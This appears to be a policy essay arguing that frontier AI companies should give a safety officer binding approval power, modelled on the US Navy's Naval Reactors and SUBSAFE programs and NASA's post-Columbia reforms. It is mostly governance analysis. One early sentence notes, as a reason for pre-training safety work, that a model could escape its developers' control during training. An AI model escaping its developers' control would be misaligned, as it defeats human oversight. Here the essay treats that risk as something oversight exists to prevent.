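# Giving AI safety officers independent technical authority on the model of Naval Reactors

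## The proposal and the problem it addresses

Frontier AI companies, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They employ people to judge how dangerous a new model is, but those people mostly advise, and senior managers decide. One proposal would give the safety lead at such a company the power to refuse approval. The role would be based on that of the director of Naval Reactors, the US government office that controls every nuclear reactor in the Navy.

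### What a company decides, and who decides it

An AI developer has to decide whether to proceed with a model at several points. Before training, it commits computing power and sets the size of the training run. During training, it can continue, pause or change course as test results come in. It may then let staff use the model in their own work. This is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. The last step is release, which can range from offering access through the company's own servers to publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes an orderly process for making such go/no-go decisions. The developer writes a structured argument that the system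 is safe enough, someone else reviews it, and then it goes to whoever makes the decision.

Decisions made before a model's release matter as much as the decision to release it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) notes that an aircraft endangers nobody until it flies, whereas a model could escape its developers' control during training. It recommends doing most of the safety work before the final training run starts, partly because release-date pressure has not yet built up. Governments have mostly left these decisions to the companies. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), legal duties apply mainly when a company releases a system to outsiders.

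Inside the company, top management usually decides. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and safeguards and sends its guidance to the company's leadership "for final decisions", as OpenAI puts it. According to the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rules for managing catastrophic risk, the group's members are themselves company leaders. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving relevant training and deployment decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found it unclear whether that officer is one of the decision-makers or an independent check on them.

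The US government now has some say as well. In June 2026 it cut off public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears, and at its request OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies. *What Should Be Done*, an essay in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, called this a licensing regime in all but name, with requirements that nobody knows.

### Why the judgment is in doubt

The people who judge a model's safety usually work for the people who want it shipped. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Jonas Schuett (2023) notes that the companies have promised to pause if their safeguards fall short of a model's abilities. A pause would be extremely costly, so everyone involved has a strong reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. He adds that the researchers who test a model during training are often the ones who built it, and they may play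 down a worrying result without realizing it. Managers at each level also gain by passing on good results, so senior leaders may see only a small part of the bad ones, a danger that *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* also describes.

A board of directors is supposed to correct for this, but it needs information to do so. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, the legal researcher Nicholas Caputo (2024) found that OpenAI's board at the time relied on the Safety Advisory Group's reports to know when to overrule the chief executive, even though the chief executive appointed the group's members and nothing protected them from removal.

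These are mostly arguments from incentives, and the direct evidence is thinner. Fortune (2025) reported accusations that OpenAI had rushed products to market before they were fully safe. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI smarter than people, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety at the company had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Roko's Basilisk's *The Office With No Veto*, a newsletter issue from August 2026, attributes Leike's exit and three others to the same cause, an office with responsibility but no authority. That explanation seems too simple, because the newsletter's own account leaves the motives for the latest exit, from a US government testing office, unknown. Leike's team had also reportedly struggled to get computing power it had been promised, which a right to block releases would not have supplied.

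### Naval Reactors and the terms it supplies

Hyman Rickover, a Navy captain who later became an admiral, took charge of the Navy's nuclear propulsion effort in 1949 and ran it for about 33 years. The first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, was under way less than eight years after the Navy formally asked for one. War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?* gives this history and counts more than 6,200 reactor-years of operation without a radiological incident, though it uses the analogy differently, to discuss who could build up the Navy's own AI program. Rickover's successors at Naval Reactors are four-star admirals who serve a nominal eight years, answer to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and can refuse work that does not meet their technical requirements. *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, published by NNSA, the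 part of the Energy Department that houses the office, credits Rickover with a culture of personal accountability that continues today. The analogy fits badly in one respect, because Naval Reactors also develops the reactors it judges, so its record can't be attributed solely to its power to refuse work.

In most companies, line management makes the final decisions on safety. Line management is the chain of managers, up to the chief executive, responsible for getting the product built and sold. An independent technical authority is a person or office that sets the technical safety requirements, decides whether a project has met them, and rules on any exceptions. Line management cannot overrule these decisions. The authority does not have to run the project or set its schedule.

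A veto is the power to stop a decision. A rule of positive approval is stronger, because nothing proceeds until the holder signs. If the holder is on leave or hasn't been told about a decision, it can go ahead under a veto but not under positive approval. Buhl and colleagues use a similar default in their safety arguments, where a system counts as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing case that it is safe.

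A waiver is formal permission to depart from a safety requirement in a particular case. Suppose a company requires certain tests to finish before staff use a new model, and the research lead wants a waiver to start with the tests half done. Whoever can grant that waiver controls the requirement in practice, even if someone else wrote it.

### The five parts of the proposal

Copying Naval Reactors into a company means copying several things that happen to come together in the Navy. They can be taken one at a time:

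1. Decision rights. The safety officer must sign before a large training run starts or continues, before internal deployment and before release. The officer also owns the requirements and grants or refuses waivers.
2. Protected appointment. Someone other than the chief executive has to agree to the appointment. The officer serves a long fixed term, and nobody can remove the officer for an unwelcome decision.
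3. Independent pay. The officer's income, and the budget of the officer's staff, do not rise when a model ships or fall when it is delayed.
4. Personal accountability. One named person answers for each approval, by law if possible, and cannot pass the blame to a committee.
5. An outside backer. Some body beyond the company's control protects the officer when the company wants the officer gone or overruled.

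A company could adopt any one of these parts without the others, but some are worth little alone. A veto, for example, gives an officer little power if the chief executive can dismiss that officer at will. The fifth part matters because formal power can fail even when its holders use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but Caputo recounts that he was back within days and that the board that dismissed him was being replaced.

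### Who has argued for stronger safety authority

The most developed proposals come from corporate risk management. They give safety staff information and access to the board without changing who makes decisions. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett 2022) adapts a scheme that is standard in banking. Product and research managers form the first line and own the risks they create. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, support and challenge them. A chief risk officer leads the second line and is the single point of accountability for the risk process. Internal auditors, the third line, check the other two and report to the board. Neither the second nor the third line has a veto. In terms of the five parts, the scheme gives the auditors some protection from management and the risk officer some accountability, but to the company and not to a court.

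The scheme is widely used. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organization followed it. Schuett found no high-quality studies on whether it reduces risk. The evidence on internal audit alone is a little better. For example, a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinationals in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though this measures only perceptions. Critics of the scheme's record in finance say that second-line staff are often too close to the profit-seekers and come to share their appetite for risk, which is the same problem AI companies have.

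Schuett's later paper focuses on the auditors. They would attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a company follows its safety policy, and would serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett concedes that senior management can capture them too. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) work out the details, including audits of release gates and of the controls on overriding them. They connect the idea to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking that their risk management is adequate. They also note that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, about three would come out between annual audits. Both papers provide a reporting line to the board, which is one piece of the proposal's second part, but they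 include none of the other four parts.

Giving the safety officer a veto may not be an improvement. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* makes its chief risk officer accountable for the risk process and expects the officer to challenge senior managers, but bars the officer from making risk decisions, because an adviser who also decides has a conflict of interest. This contradicts the Naval Reactors approach. An officer who has approved an AI model has a stake in its turning out to be safe, and may become a worse critic of it. But managers under deadline can ignore an officer who only advises. Which danger is greater probably depends on how much the managers stand to lose by waiting, which at a frontier AI company is a great deal.

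Two bloggers argued for vetoes when OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Akash, in *OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, wanted to give one each to the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and the head of the Preparedness team, which tests the models. Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, went further and wanted risky decisions to require the agreement of all four bodies involved: the testing team, the advisory group, the company's leadership and the board. Each would also have an emergency stop. Zvi cited the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers could advise against the launch but could not block it. The comparison assumes that engineers with a veto would have withstood the same pressure. Zvi also argued that the power to stop has to apply before a model reaches the highest risk level, because a rule that halts development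 at that point leaves the company with a model that is already that dangerous.

Both posts cover only decision rights. A commenter on Akash's post pointed out that once a job carries a veto, the company will choose a different kind of person for it. A cautious expert who has to persuade people may do more good than a veto-holder who never spots a problem, so the first part of the proposal may backfire without the second.

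Caputo starts from the second part and uses independent agencies as the model. The Federal Reserve's governors, for example, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. OpenAI's safety groups would get protection from removal, the board would have to ratify appointments, and a fund that does not depend on the company's growth would pay for their work. This proposal goes further than any other proposal for companies in setting the conditions of the job. However, it gives the safety groups no veto and no legal liability, and their authority would come from the company's own board. Caputo says outside regulation would still be necessary.

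Stix and colleagues would put the decision outside the management chain, though only for internal deployment. An internal team would test the model and write a report, and an independent board would then decide which staff, if any, may use the model and for what. The board could consist of outside experts appointed by the company or, as models come to matter for national security, of government officials. A board of officials comes close to an outside backer. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that a board of outside experts is only as strong as its protection from people who could disband or overrule it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, would solve that problem with an act of Congress giving a board of technical experts binding authority over new training runs, but the plan is for a government project, where the state is already in charge.

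Much of the work of 2026 looks for a check outside the company instead:

- *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of third-party verification, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking designed to withstand deception.
- Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* discusses a family of plans in which the state licenses private organizations that compete to certify developers.
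- Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants mandatory standards that rest on government authority, since those who may gain from weak oversight should not write their own rules.

Any of these could strengthen a safety officer's hand. None of them gives anyone inside the company the right to refuse.

The proposals for companies compare as follows.

| Proposal | Decision rights | Protected appointment | Independent pay | Personal accountability | Outside backer |
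|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett, three lines | No | Partly: auditors report to the board | No | Partly: one officer answers for the process | No |
| Schuett, internal audit | No | Partly: auditors report to the board | No | No | No |
| Gomez and colleagues | No | Partly: auditors report to the board | No | No | No |
| *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* | No, on principle | Partly: auditors report to the board | No | Partly: one officer answers for the process | No |
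| Akash | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Zvi | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Caputo | No | Yes | Partly: a separate fund, but no rule on shares | No | No |
| Stix and colleagues | Yes, for internal deployment | No | No | No | Partly: government officials may sit on the board |

None of these proposals contains all five parts, and no other published proposal is known to. The closest match, Caputo's, leaves out the power to refuse, the part most people would think of first.

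## How Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE hold their authority

The director of Naval Reactors gets power from a short executive order, a one-sentence statute that keeps the order in force, and several thousand engineers. SUBSAFE, another Navy model of safety authority, certifies that submarines are watertight and can get back to the surface. The AI proposal draws on both, although their principles are nearly opposite.

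### Executive Order 12344

President Reagan signed the order on February 1, 1982, the day Rickover left the job. Its stated purpose was to preserve the structure and practices the program had developed. The Reagan Library (1982) publishes the full text, which has ten sections.

Sections 1 and 2 divide the program between a unit in the Department of Energy and a unit in the Department of the Navy, and put the same person in charge of both. If the Navy dislikes the director's answer, it can't ask the Energy Department's reactor office for a different one, because the director runs that office too. The director can be a civilian or a naval officer, active or retired, but Section 2 requires a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion.

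Under Section 3, the Secretary of Energy and the Secretary of the Navy each appoint the director for their own department, with the president's approval. The term is eight years, and the secretaries can end it early or extend it only if they both agree. They don't have to show cause, so the director is less protected in that respect than the Federal Reserve's governors. The protection comes from requiring two officials with different concerns to agree. It would probably do little against a determined president, since both secretaries work for the president.

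Of the six directors who have served and left since Rickover, four stayed about eight years and Admiral Kinnaird McKee stayed nearly seven. Admiral John Richardson left in 2015, after less than three years, to become Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's top officer. A fixed term makes the director hard to fire, but the director can still be promoted out of the job before the term ends.

Under section 4, if the director is a naval officer, the president nominates that officer for the grade of admiral. This is the same rank as the Chief of Naval Operations, to whom the director reports. The departments set a civilian director's rate of pay at the time of appointment.

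The director's responsibilities, listed in Sections 5, 7 and 8, run from research and design through purchasing, construction, inspection, certification, testing, operating procedures and maintenance to final disposal. The director prescribes and enforces the safety standards and has a say in choosing, training and assigning the people who supervise, operate or maintain the reactors. Within the Energy Department, the director directly supervises the program's two laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, and its land-based prototype reactors.

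Sections 6 and 9 of the order set the reporting lines. In the Navy, the director reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations. In the Energy Department, the order put an assistant secretary between the director and the Secretary of Energy but gave the director direct access to the secretary. The director also has direct access to the Secretary of the Navy and to everyone in government who runs or maintains the reactors. Officials in between therefore have no formal power to filter what the director tells either secretary, or what a technician tells the director.

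The power to refuse comes from the order's list of duties, because an official responsible for certifying and testing a reactor can decline to certify it. The order does not mention a veto or a waiver. Anyone drafting a similar charter for an AI company might conclude that the list of duties matters more than the word "veto".

### The statute that keeps the order in force

A president can ordinarily revoke an earlier president's executive order with a signature. In October 1984 Congress prevented this for the Naval Reactors order by enacting that its provisions "shall remain in force until changed by law". Rickover had depended on personal allies in Congress to stay in office, but his successors have a rule that applies to whoever holds the post.

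Congress has since changed the arrangement without weakening it much. In 1999 it moved the office into the new NNSA and made the director one of that agency's deputy administrators. Under the U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*, the director reports to the Secretary of Energy through the head of NNSA but keeps direct access to the secretary. *Naval reactor and military application programs*, also in the U.S. Code, treats the Energy Department's half of the office as a unit that Congress established.

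The 1984 sentence was for years at 50 U.S.C. 2511, where the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* reprinted the order beneath it. On December 18, 2025, Congress repealed that section and moved the sentence to title 10, which governs the armed forces. It is now at 10 U.S.C. 6102, the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025). Its wording is identical, and the director's powers did not change.

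The statute protects the office more than the person in it. If the two secretaries agree, they can still replace a director they find too strict, but they cannot abolish the eight-year term, merge the job into line management or drop the technical qualification for the next appointee.

### Engineers, laboratories and inspectors

The director's legal authority would mean little if the director had to rely on other people's engineers to judge whether a reactor was safe. NASA (2003) gives the fullest public account of the office's staff and methods, which NASA studied to find better ways to manage human spaceflight. A senior Naval Reactors official checked the account for accuracy, so it is reliable on procedure, but it also describes the office in a way the office was content with.

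At that time headquarters had about 380 people, 300 of them engineers, and another 240 worked in field offices. Twenty-five section heads reported directly to the director, with generally no more than two technical levels below them. Even the head of public communications had technical training. Bettis and Knolls together employed about 5,500 people and worked for no other customer.

The Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives a budget of $2.134 billion for fiscal 2026 and requests $2.394 billion for 2027, excluding the Navy's own spending on the program. Of the 2026 sum, $61.5 million, or about 3%, is for "program direction", which covers the 246 federal employees who set policy and oversee the laboratories and contractors. Nearly all the rest is for developing reactors, running and replacing facilities, cleaning up old sites and handling spent fuel.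 A safety officer who wanted only the power to judge would not need a budget of this size, but the officials who judge at Naval Reactors can call on laboratories that know the technology as well as anyone seeking approval.

The laboratories also have some independence. Each must send headquarters its technical recommendations without first finding out what headquarters wants to hear. When one laboratory leads a design, the other reviews it. The companies that run the laboratories receive their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses, so finishing early does not earn them a larger fee.

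A recommendation from a laboratory goes to the headquarters engineer responsible for the component involved, who drafts a reply and circulates it to every section affected. Each reviewer has to be satisfied that the action is sound in their own specialty and makes sense overall. A copy on pink paper goes to the director, who can put the reply on hold. If the engineers can't settle a disagreement, the dissenters write down their case and the director decides. This positive approval rule applies to thousands of small, everyday engineering decisions long before anyone asks to start a reactor.

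Starting a reactor requires a separate approval. After a headquarters team examines the crew, the director personally authorizes the first self-sustaining chain reaction. The director also supervises the ship's first voyage under nuclear power. Admiral William Houston, the current director, told a Senate subcommittee that he had led sea trials on two submarines in 2025 (*Statement of Admiral William Houston*, 2026). An official who goes to sea on a new submarine has a personal reason to get the approval right.

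The office also stations its own staff at the laboratories and shipyards, with about 70 at each laboratory and between 6 and 20 at each of six shipyards in 2003. They show up unannounced on any shift and can stop an unsafe operation immediately. Their chiefs come from headquarters and often return there to the highest posts, so a career at Naval Reactors does not depend on pleasing a shipyard.

Ships' crews belong to the fleet and obey their captains, but the director also helps select and train their nuclear operators. The program trains every nuclear operator in the fleet, and Houston interviews hundreds of officer candidates himself, a practice that goes back to Rickover. According to NASA, most operators must requalify every two years. A separate board examines each ship's engineering department annually, using the director's standards.

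Naval Reactors' responsibility lasts until disposal. In 2026, more than 75 years after the program began, it got back the cleared site of the Idaho prototype that supported the development of Nautilus. NASA's team thought this long horizon discourages quick fixes because engineers expect to be responsible for their decisions for the rest of their careers.

### Naval Reactors polices its own program

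Naval Reactors has great authority over reactors, but it holds that authority as line management, not as a safety office separate from the people who build them. NASA found that Naval Reactors had "total programmatic and safety responsibility" for nuclear propulsion. It develops the reactors, manages the contracts and schedules, sets the safety requirements and checks compliance.

One of Naval Reactors' 25 sections, Reactor Safety and Analysis, prepares the formal safety analyses and reviews other sections' work. Its head has no system to build and so is relatively free of cost pressure. But the section has the same standing as the others and no special veto, and a dispute over safety goes up to the director like any other technical dispute. The laboratories have independent safety committees that comment on proposals without approving or rejecting them, and each laboratory's general manager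 settles disagreements.

On paper, this resembles how OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works now. The main difference is the leader. The director of Naval Reactors must be an expert, serves a long term, has nothing to sell, and answers to two departments. An AI company that gave its existing safety team a veto would therefore be trying an arrangement that Naval Reactors has never used.

The admirals who buy submarines, the shipyards that build them, and the fleet that sails them all want the work finished, but none of them can overrule the director of Naval Reactors on a reactor. Inside the program, the director is responsible for both schedule and safety and has to weigh one against the other. NASA's team accepted the office's view that managing its own projects keeps budget and schedule pressure away from safety. That is only partly convincing, because a director who is responsible for delivering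 reactors feels the deadline too. The arrangement depends heavily on the director's judgment, and Rickover, who had much the same control, sometimes abused it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian power plants, and its advisory committee on reactor safety review each new class of naval reactor. NASA listed no other regular outside review of reactor safety.

### How SUBSAFE divides the work

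The Navy created SUBSAFE in response to the loss of the nuclear submarine USS Thresher, which sank during a deep test dive off New England on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The exact cause remains unknown. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to a House committee, presents the Navy's best reconstruction, in which a pipe joint failed and water flooded the engine room. Salt spray shorted out electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew then tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

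The Navy had a warning before Thresher was lost. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. Fourteen percent were substandard. At that rate, the whole submarine would have had more than 400 bad joints. Nobody responsible for upholding the technical requirement had the power to hold the ship while inspectors checked the rest, or at least nobody used that power.

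The Navy created SUBSAFE within two months. The program covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out or bring it back to the surface. Fire, weapons and the reactor belong to other programs. As of 2003, three separate offices ran it within the Naval Sea Systems Command, the organization that designs, buys and maintains the Navy's ships:

- The program manager gets a submarine built or overhauled, and is responsible for cost, schedule and compliance with the requirements.
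- The technical authority, under the Navy's chief engineer, owns the requirements. Named experts hold formal warrants for particular technical areas and are personally accountable for their decisions.
- The submarine safety and quality assurance office audits the shipyards and other organizations to verify that the work complies.

Before a submarine goes to sea, the program manager collects signed weld forms, test results and other records as evidence for every item on a checklist. A missing record leaves no basis for certification, however good the work was. The program manager then presents the package to a certifying official, with the technical authority's representative and the safety office present and in agreement. Any of them can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. After sea trials, the submarine undergoes another review before it may operate without restrictions.

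The separation has limits. The certifying official for a new submarine is the executive in charge of buying submarines, so the last signature belongs to line management, though it counts only if the others agree. The safety office and one of the technical offices also sat in the same directorate as the managers of major overhauls. Disputes over new submarines can go up to an assistant secretary of the Navy, and disputes over overhauls to the head of the Naval Sea Systems Command, though NASA noted that very few get that far. Under SUBSAFE, the program manager cannot overrule the technical authority, but these higher officials can.

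### Who can grant a waiver

The two programs differ most clearly when somebody wants to depart from a requirement. In SUBSAFE, the program manager has to request a waiver. The warrant holder for that technical area identifies the risk, decides whether it is acceptable, and approves or refuses the waiver after discussing it with the program manager and the safety office. The Navy's rule at the time let program managers "select from among technically acceptable alternatives". They had a good deal of freedom over cost and schedule, but could not decide what was technically acceptable.

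At Naval Reactors, the technical sections own the requirements, and a change needs the agreement of every section it affects. The director has the final say. A shipyard that wants an exception has to persuade an outside body, much as a SUBSAFE program manager does. But when one of the office's own project officers wants an exception, the director is also responsible for the project. Both programs keep waivers rare by writing requirements that engineers can meet, so an exception means something unusual has happened. A safety officer who inherited aspirational requirements would face a steady flow of waiver requests, and would either grant most of them or halt the company's work.

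### What the AI proposal copies

The proposal for AI companies is named after Naval Reactors, but much of its structure comes from SUBSAFE. Its safety officer would judge what other people build, as SUBSAFE's technical authority does. The officer's long fixed term, protection from removal and outside backing are modeled on those of the director of Naval Reactors.

| | Naval Reactors | SUBSAFE (as of 2003) | AI proposal |
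|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the system | Naval Reactors and its contractors | Program managers and shipyards | Research and product managers |
| Who owns the requirements | Technical sections under the director | Technical authority | Safety officer |
| Who grants waivers | The same sections, with the director deciding disputes | Technical authority | Safety officer |
| Who checks compliance | Naval Reactors' own inspectors | A separate safety office | Undecided |
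| Who settles a deadlock | The director | An official above both sides | The safety officer |
| What protects the decision-maker | Eight-year term, backed by statute | A formal warrant and a separate chain of command | Long term and an outside backer |

A company that copied Naval Reactors literally would instead put one technical expert in charge of both building and judging its models, give that person eight years in the job, and forbid the chief executive to interfere. This would free the decision from the sales department, but it would leave the builders judging their own work, which is what made their judgment suspect in the first place.

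SUBSAFE partly addresses the objection that an adviser who also makes decisions has a conflict of interest. Warrant holders have that conflict, but a separate office, which has no approvals of its own to defend, audits the work. An AI company following SUBSAFE would therefore keep its safety officer separate from its internal auditors, and Schuett's proposed audit function would complement a veto. If one team wrote the requirements, granted exceptions and checked compliance, the company would be combining those roles as Naval Reactors does, but without Naval Reactors' laboratories.

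Separation also has drawbacks. NASA's team warned that each added veto-holder reduces the project manager's authority and accountability. Responsibility for safety then moves up to whoever oversees them all. In the Navy, that is a senior official who does not run the project. In an AI company, it is usually the chief executive, who has a stake in the release, so the proposal has to assign that responsibility to someone else. The team also observed that independent reviewers tend to know less about the system. Naval Reactors avoids that problem by having builders and reviewers in one office, and SUBSAFE manages it by requiring warrant holders to be experts in a narrow field.

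### The safety record

The Department of Energy (2025) counted 97 naval reactors in operation at the end of 2024, with more than 7,600 reactor-years of experience and more than 177 million miles traveled. Seapower's *Naval Reactors Celebrates 75 Years* reports that the program had operated 273 reactor plants of 33 designs by its 75th anniversary. When the program had about 5,900 reactor-years of experience, NNSA stated that there had never been a reactor accident, or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. The Department of Energy still describes the program's entire operating record as safe.

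A record with no accidents limits how high the risk could plausibly be, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero. If the true rate were a constant one accident per 2,500 reactor-years, the chance of getting through 7,600 reactor-years without one would be e^(−7,600/2,500), or about 5%, so the true rate is probably lower. But with 97 reactors running, a rate of one in 2,500 would mean an accident about every 26 years, which is not negligible. The record is very good, but it is consistent with a fairly wide range of underlying risks.

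Much of the information about Naval Reactors comes from the program itself, but Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, spent 14 months in the early 1990s examining its laboratories and prototype sites with full access. According to NASA, the auditors read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 incident reports from the land-based prototypes. Most concerned problems such as blown fuses and loose wires, and the auditors found no significant deficiencies. This is evidence that Naval Reactors reports small problems honestly, at least on land.

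It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the director's legal position. Naval reactors have large safety margins, regulate themselves to a degree and give operators a long time to respond. NASA's team contrasted them with the space shuttle and the rest of the submarine, where failures can become catastrophes much faster. The office chose those designs, so its structure may deserve some credit for them, but generous funding, military discipline and suppliers who have worked for the same customer for decades deserve credit too. No other American office has run naval reactors under different rules, so there is nothing to compare it with. Naval reactor designs also change much more slowly than AI models. The Energy Department puts the gap between its last two submarine propulsion designs at 22 years, while a frontier AI company releases a major model every few months.

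The record also counts only reactor accidents. The shutdown of the nuclear submarine Thresher's reactor was one step in the probable sequence that killed its crew, but the loss is not in the Naval Reactors record because the reactor did not cause a radiological accident. An AI safety officer who defined harm narrowly could have a similarly clean record while the company did other kinds of damage.

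For SUBSAFE, at least, losses can be compared before and after the program began. Sullivan testified that the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. In the next forty years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which went down in 1968 with 99 men. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and the evidence suggested a cause that the program would not have prevented. At the old rate the Navy would have expected about thirteen losses, so the improvement is far too large to be luck. Part of it must come from better submarines, however, since the earlier period includes boats from the First World War. The Navy also changed its designs, shipyard practices and operating procedures at about the same time, after Thresher.

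The separate safety office cannot explain the whole improvement, because the Navy did not set it up as an independent office until September 1985. For its first 22 years, SUBSAFE had requirements, certification and audits without that office, and lost no certified submarine. But the program was deteriorating. After audits by the new office found discrepancies and components failed, the chief engineer convened senior experts to investigate. They found complacency "fostered by past success" and people who had begun to treat requirements as goals. An office whose only task was to check compliance helped find these problems without a sinking to reveal them, which is better evidence for separating the checker from the builder than the count of lost submarines.

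## What happened when NASA copied the Navy

NASA made the best-documented attempt to copy the Navy's safety authority after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home on February 1, 2003, killing all seven people aboard. By mid-2005 NASA had an independent technical authority modeled on the Navy's, and in 2006 a new administrator reorganized it.

### Safety staff who worked for the shuttle program

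About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and broke open the front edge of the left wing. Two weeks later, as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas entered through the hole and melted the wing from the inside. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blames NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam.

Engineers had studied the foam strike while Columbia was in orbit and had asked for pictures of the wing. Shuttle managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without pictures that could have been decisive. Safety staff took part in the main groups handling the question but were largely silent. The Board attributed their silence to a lack of resources and of technical capability of their own.

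The shuttle program bought its safety services from NASA's centers, the field sites where most of the agency's engineers work. The program therefore paid the people who oversaw it, and its budget determined how much oversight it got. The shuttle program manager, who was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety, had a safety staff of one. A division chief at the Johnson center in Houston represented the center, the program and headquarters at once, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities before each launch.

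NASA's headquarters safety office already signed the certificate of flight readiness, so the shuttle formally had something close to the positive approval that the AI proposal asks for. The signature was a weak check because the safety staff could not do their own detailed analysis, and in meetings the people they were checking almost always knew more. An AI company that gave its safety lead the authority to sign off and nothing else would repeat this arrangement.

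The program also controlled waivers of its own technical requirements. NASA listed 4,222 hazards that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them, about three quarters, had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission had already told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority and independence from the programs. NASA created the office but didn't give it direct authority, and safety staff at the centers still depended on the programs for money. Congress's auditors complained about this funding arrangement in 1990. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" needed for a launch, so that it could stop any flight. The Board thought this proposal was imperfect and asked for independent control over the requirements as well.

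### Why the Board turned to the Navy

NASA had started studying the Navy before the Columbia accident. Sean O'Keefe, then its administrator, set up a benchmarking exchange in which NASA staff examined SUBSAFE from July to December 2002. They delivered NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) six weeks before the accident and began visiting Naval Reactors in January 2003. The Board learned from the comparison that Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident since 1996, while NASA had no similar training program based on its own accidents.

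The Board considered recommending better procedures or permanently grounding the shuttle, but decided that changing the organization had the best chance of working. Besides the two Navy programs, its models included the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center that independently checks Air Force launches. Rockets launched under that system had a failure rate of 2.9%, against 14.6% for commercial launches. The two groups probably differed in other ways too, so independent checks may not explain the whole gap.

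The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded from these cases that whoever has authority over technical requirements should be separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. This describes SUBSAFE better than Naval Reactors, whose director is responsible for technical requirements as well as cost and schedule, so the Board was mostly recommending the SUBSAFE model.

### The recommendation

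The Board wanted NASA to establish an independent "Technical Engineering Authority" for the shuttle, which would at a minimum:

- set and maintain the technical standards for every part of the program
- be the only body that could grant waivers from them
- run the hazard reporting systems and analyze risk across the whole shuttle
- decide what counts as an anomalous event
- verify independently that each shuttle was ready to launch

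NASA headquarters would fund the technical authority directly, and the authority would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". Another recommendation was to give the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct authority over all shuttle safety staff.

Before flying again, NASA only had to prepare a detailed plan for doing this, not carry it out. It then had to report its progress to Congress every year. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *A Look Ahead* (2003) predicted that the energy that follows an accident would "inevitably dissipate over time", and left enforcement to the White House and Congress.

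At a 2003 hearing of the House Committee on Science, *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*, chairman Sherwood Boehlert worried that NASA was "trumpeting changes in its safety organization" that addressed none of the problems the Board had found. NASA did, however, accept the Board's finding that its safety and engineering organizations "lack authority and independence", and in *Organizational Structure*, a response to the Board, it applied that finding to the whole agency.

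### From warranted engineers to the NASA centers

O'Keefe chose Rear Admiral Walter Cantrell, who had briefed the Board on SUBSAFE, to build the new authority. According to SpaceNews, Cantrell was to report to NASA's chief engineer. That put him a step further from the head of his agency than the director of Naval Reactors, who can go directly to the secretaries of both departments.

Under the policy NASA issued in July 2005, the administrator delegated technical authority to the chief engineer, who passed it on to experts through personal warrants, as the Navy does in SUBSAFE. The shuttle had three system warrant holders, for the orbiter, propulsion and ground operations. A fourth covered the space station, and others covered engineering disciplines across the agency. Warrant holders set the requirements in their areas and approved or refused exceptions. They could not report to a program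 manager, and they charged their time to a headquarters fund. On questions of human safety, a warrant holder had the same standing as the program manager, and headquarters settled disagreements between the two.

This was close to what the Board had asked for, except that the warrant holders did not form an organization. They had a title, a budget code and a network of "trusted agents" at the centers who gathered and analyzed data for them. NASA also set up an engineering and safety center that could lend them experts for urgent problems.

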